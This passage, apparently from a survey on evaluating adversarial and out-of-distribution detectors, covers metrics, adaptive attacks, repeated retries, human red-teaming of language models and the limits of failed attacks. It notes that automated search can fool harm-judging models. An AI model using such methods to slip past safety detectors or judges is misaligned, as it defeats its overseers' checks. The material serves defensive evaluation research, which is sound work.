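Randomness also lets an attacker retry the same image until the detector accepts it. If a detector accepts a given attacked image 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through. The designer should state how many attempts the system allows and report the attacker's success rate over that many attempts.

### What to report

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector, as Carlini and Wagner point out. On an even mix of normal and attacked images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches 90% of attacks but flags 70% of normal images. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, and ideally the whole ROC curve.

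The AUROC can be just as misleading. Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore and 15 other detectors on ten attacks that weren't designed to evade detection, and TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four networks. But on ResNet-50, that average was only 0.621. At a 5% false alarm rate, TriScore caught 13.2% of the attacked images, and catching 95% of them would have required flagging 88.6% of normal images on average.

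The joint success rate should cover only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks, as they apparently did at the highest weights in the TriScore table. The researcher should also combine attacks image by image, counting a success if any attack works on that image. If one attack defeats the system on half the images and another defeats it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting success against the perturbation budget, up to a budget at which every attack succeeds. If the curve never reaches 100%, the attack is probably broken.

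The test should use several datasets because results on MNIST may not carry over to photographs, as the early detectors showed. Carlini and Wagner expected that researchers would eventually need datasets harder than CIFAR-10, such as ImageNet.

### Claims about out-of-distribution inputs

A detector for out-of-distribution inputs needs test collections that its designer didn't use for training or for choosing settings. Some of these collections should be close to the normal data, because averages can hide poor results on hard cases. With ResNet-50, TriScore's AUROC was 0.875 on photographs of plants from iNaturalist but only 0.699 on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD collection. To catch 95% of the SSB-Hard images, TriScore would have to flag 76% of normal ones.

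If a score is meant to work with any classifier, the test should also cover several networks. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing an energy score, had the highest average AUROC of all the detectors on ResNet-50, at 0.889, but fell to 0.670 on ViT-B/16. Gursoy and Mansard set all of TriScore's parameters from normal images alone, so they could not have tuned it to the test outliers. TriScore never did as badly as SCALE's worst result, but seven of the 15 other detectors had a higher average AUROC on unaltered outliers.

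These tests don't replace an adaptive attack if the designer also claims that the score is secure. TriScore reached an average AUROC of about 0.80 on unaltered outliers with ResNet-50, but an adaptive attack got 96% of images past both the detector and the classifier.

### Human attackers and released code

Simple gradient searches find attacks on image models much more reliably than people do, but people did better than automated search against language models in Nasr and colleagues' competition. The researchers recommend telling human testers how the defence works. They also advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since the person who built a system is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

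A person should also check the attacks that appear to succeed. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but an automated search can find inputs that make this model label a harmless answer harmful, without defeating the system under test. Nasr and colleagues manually checked all their successful attacks.

Releasing code lets other people repeat the test and try attacks that the designer missed. Carlini and colleagues report that one group examining defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the exact trained model used in the test and a single command that runs the whole defence on an input. A rebuilt detector may differ from the original in some important detail, so people can dispute whether an attack on it would also work on the original.

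### What a failed attack establishes

A successful attack within the stated limits disproves a claim of robustness, but an unsuccessful one shows only that a particular search failed. If an attack fails on all 1,000 test images, its true success rate on similar images is probably below 0.3%, but a different attack might still succeed on every one.

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences and got past all of them, even though almost all of the designers had run adaptive attacks. They add that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Resisting the attacks that broke earlier detectors is therefore only a basic check.

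Standard attack software is not a sufficient test. Tramèr and colleagues compared their own attacks with AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defences. On two of the four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while their attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors. A designer can train the detector against an adaptive attack, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes, but should then test it with a different one, because Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can become specialised in resisting the attack used in its training.

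An attack's failures are better evidence of robustness when the attack is simple and further effort barely improves it. After lowering the robust accuracy of Yin and colleagues' detector to 11%, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps and tried ten random starting points per image, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The detector also used ordinary networks that showed no sign of misleading gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a much stronger attack was unlikely, though they had no proof.

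Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within the perturbation budget can succeed. But Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover only the images the designer checked, so they give no guarantee for the next image a user sends.
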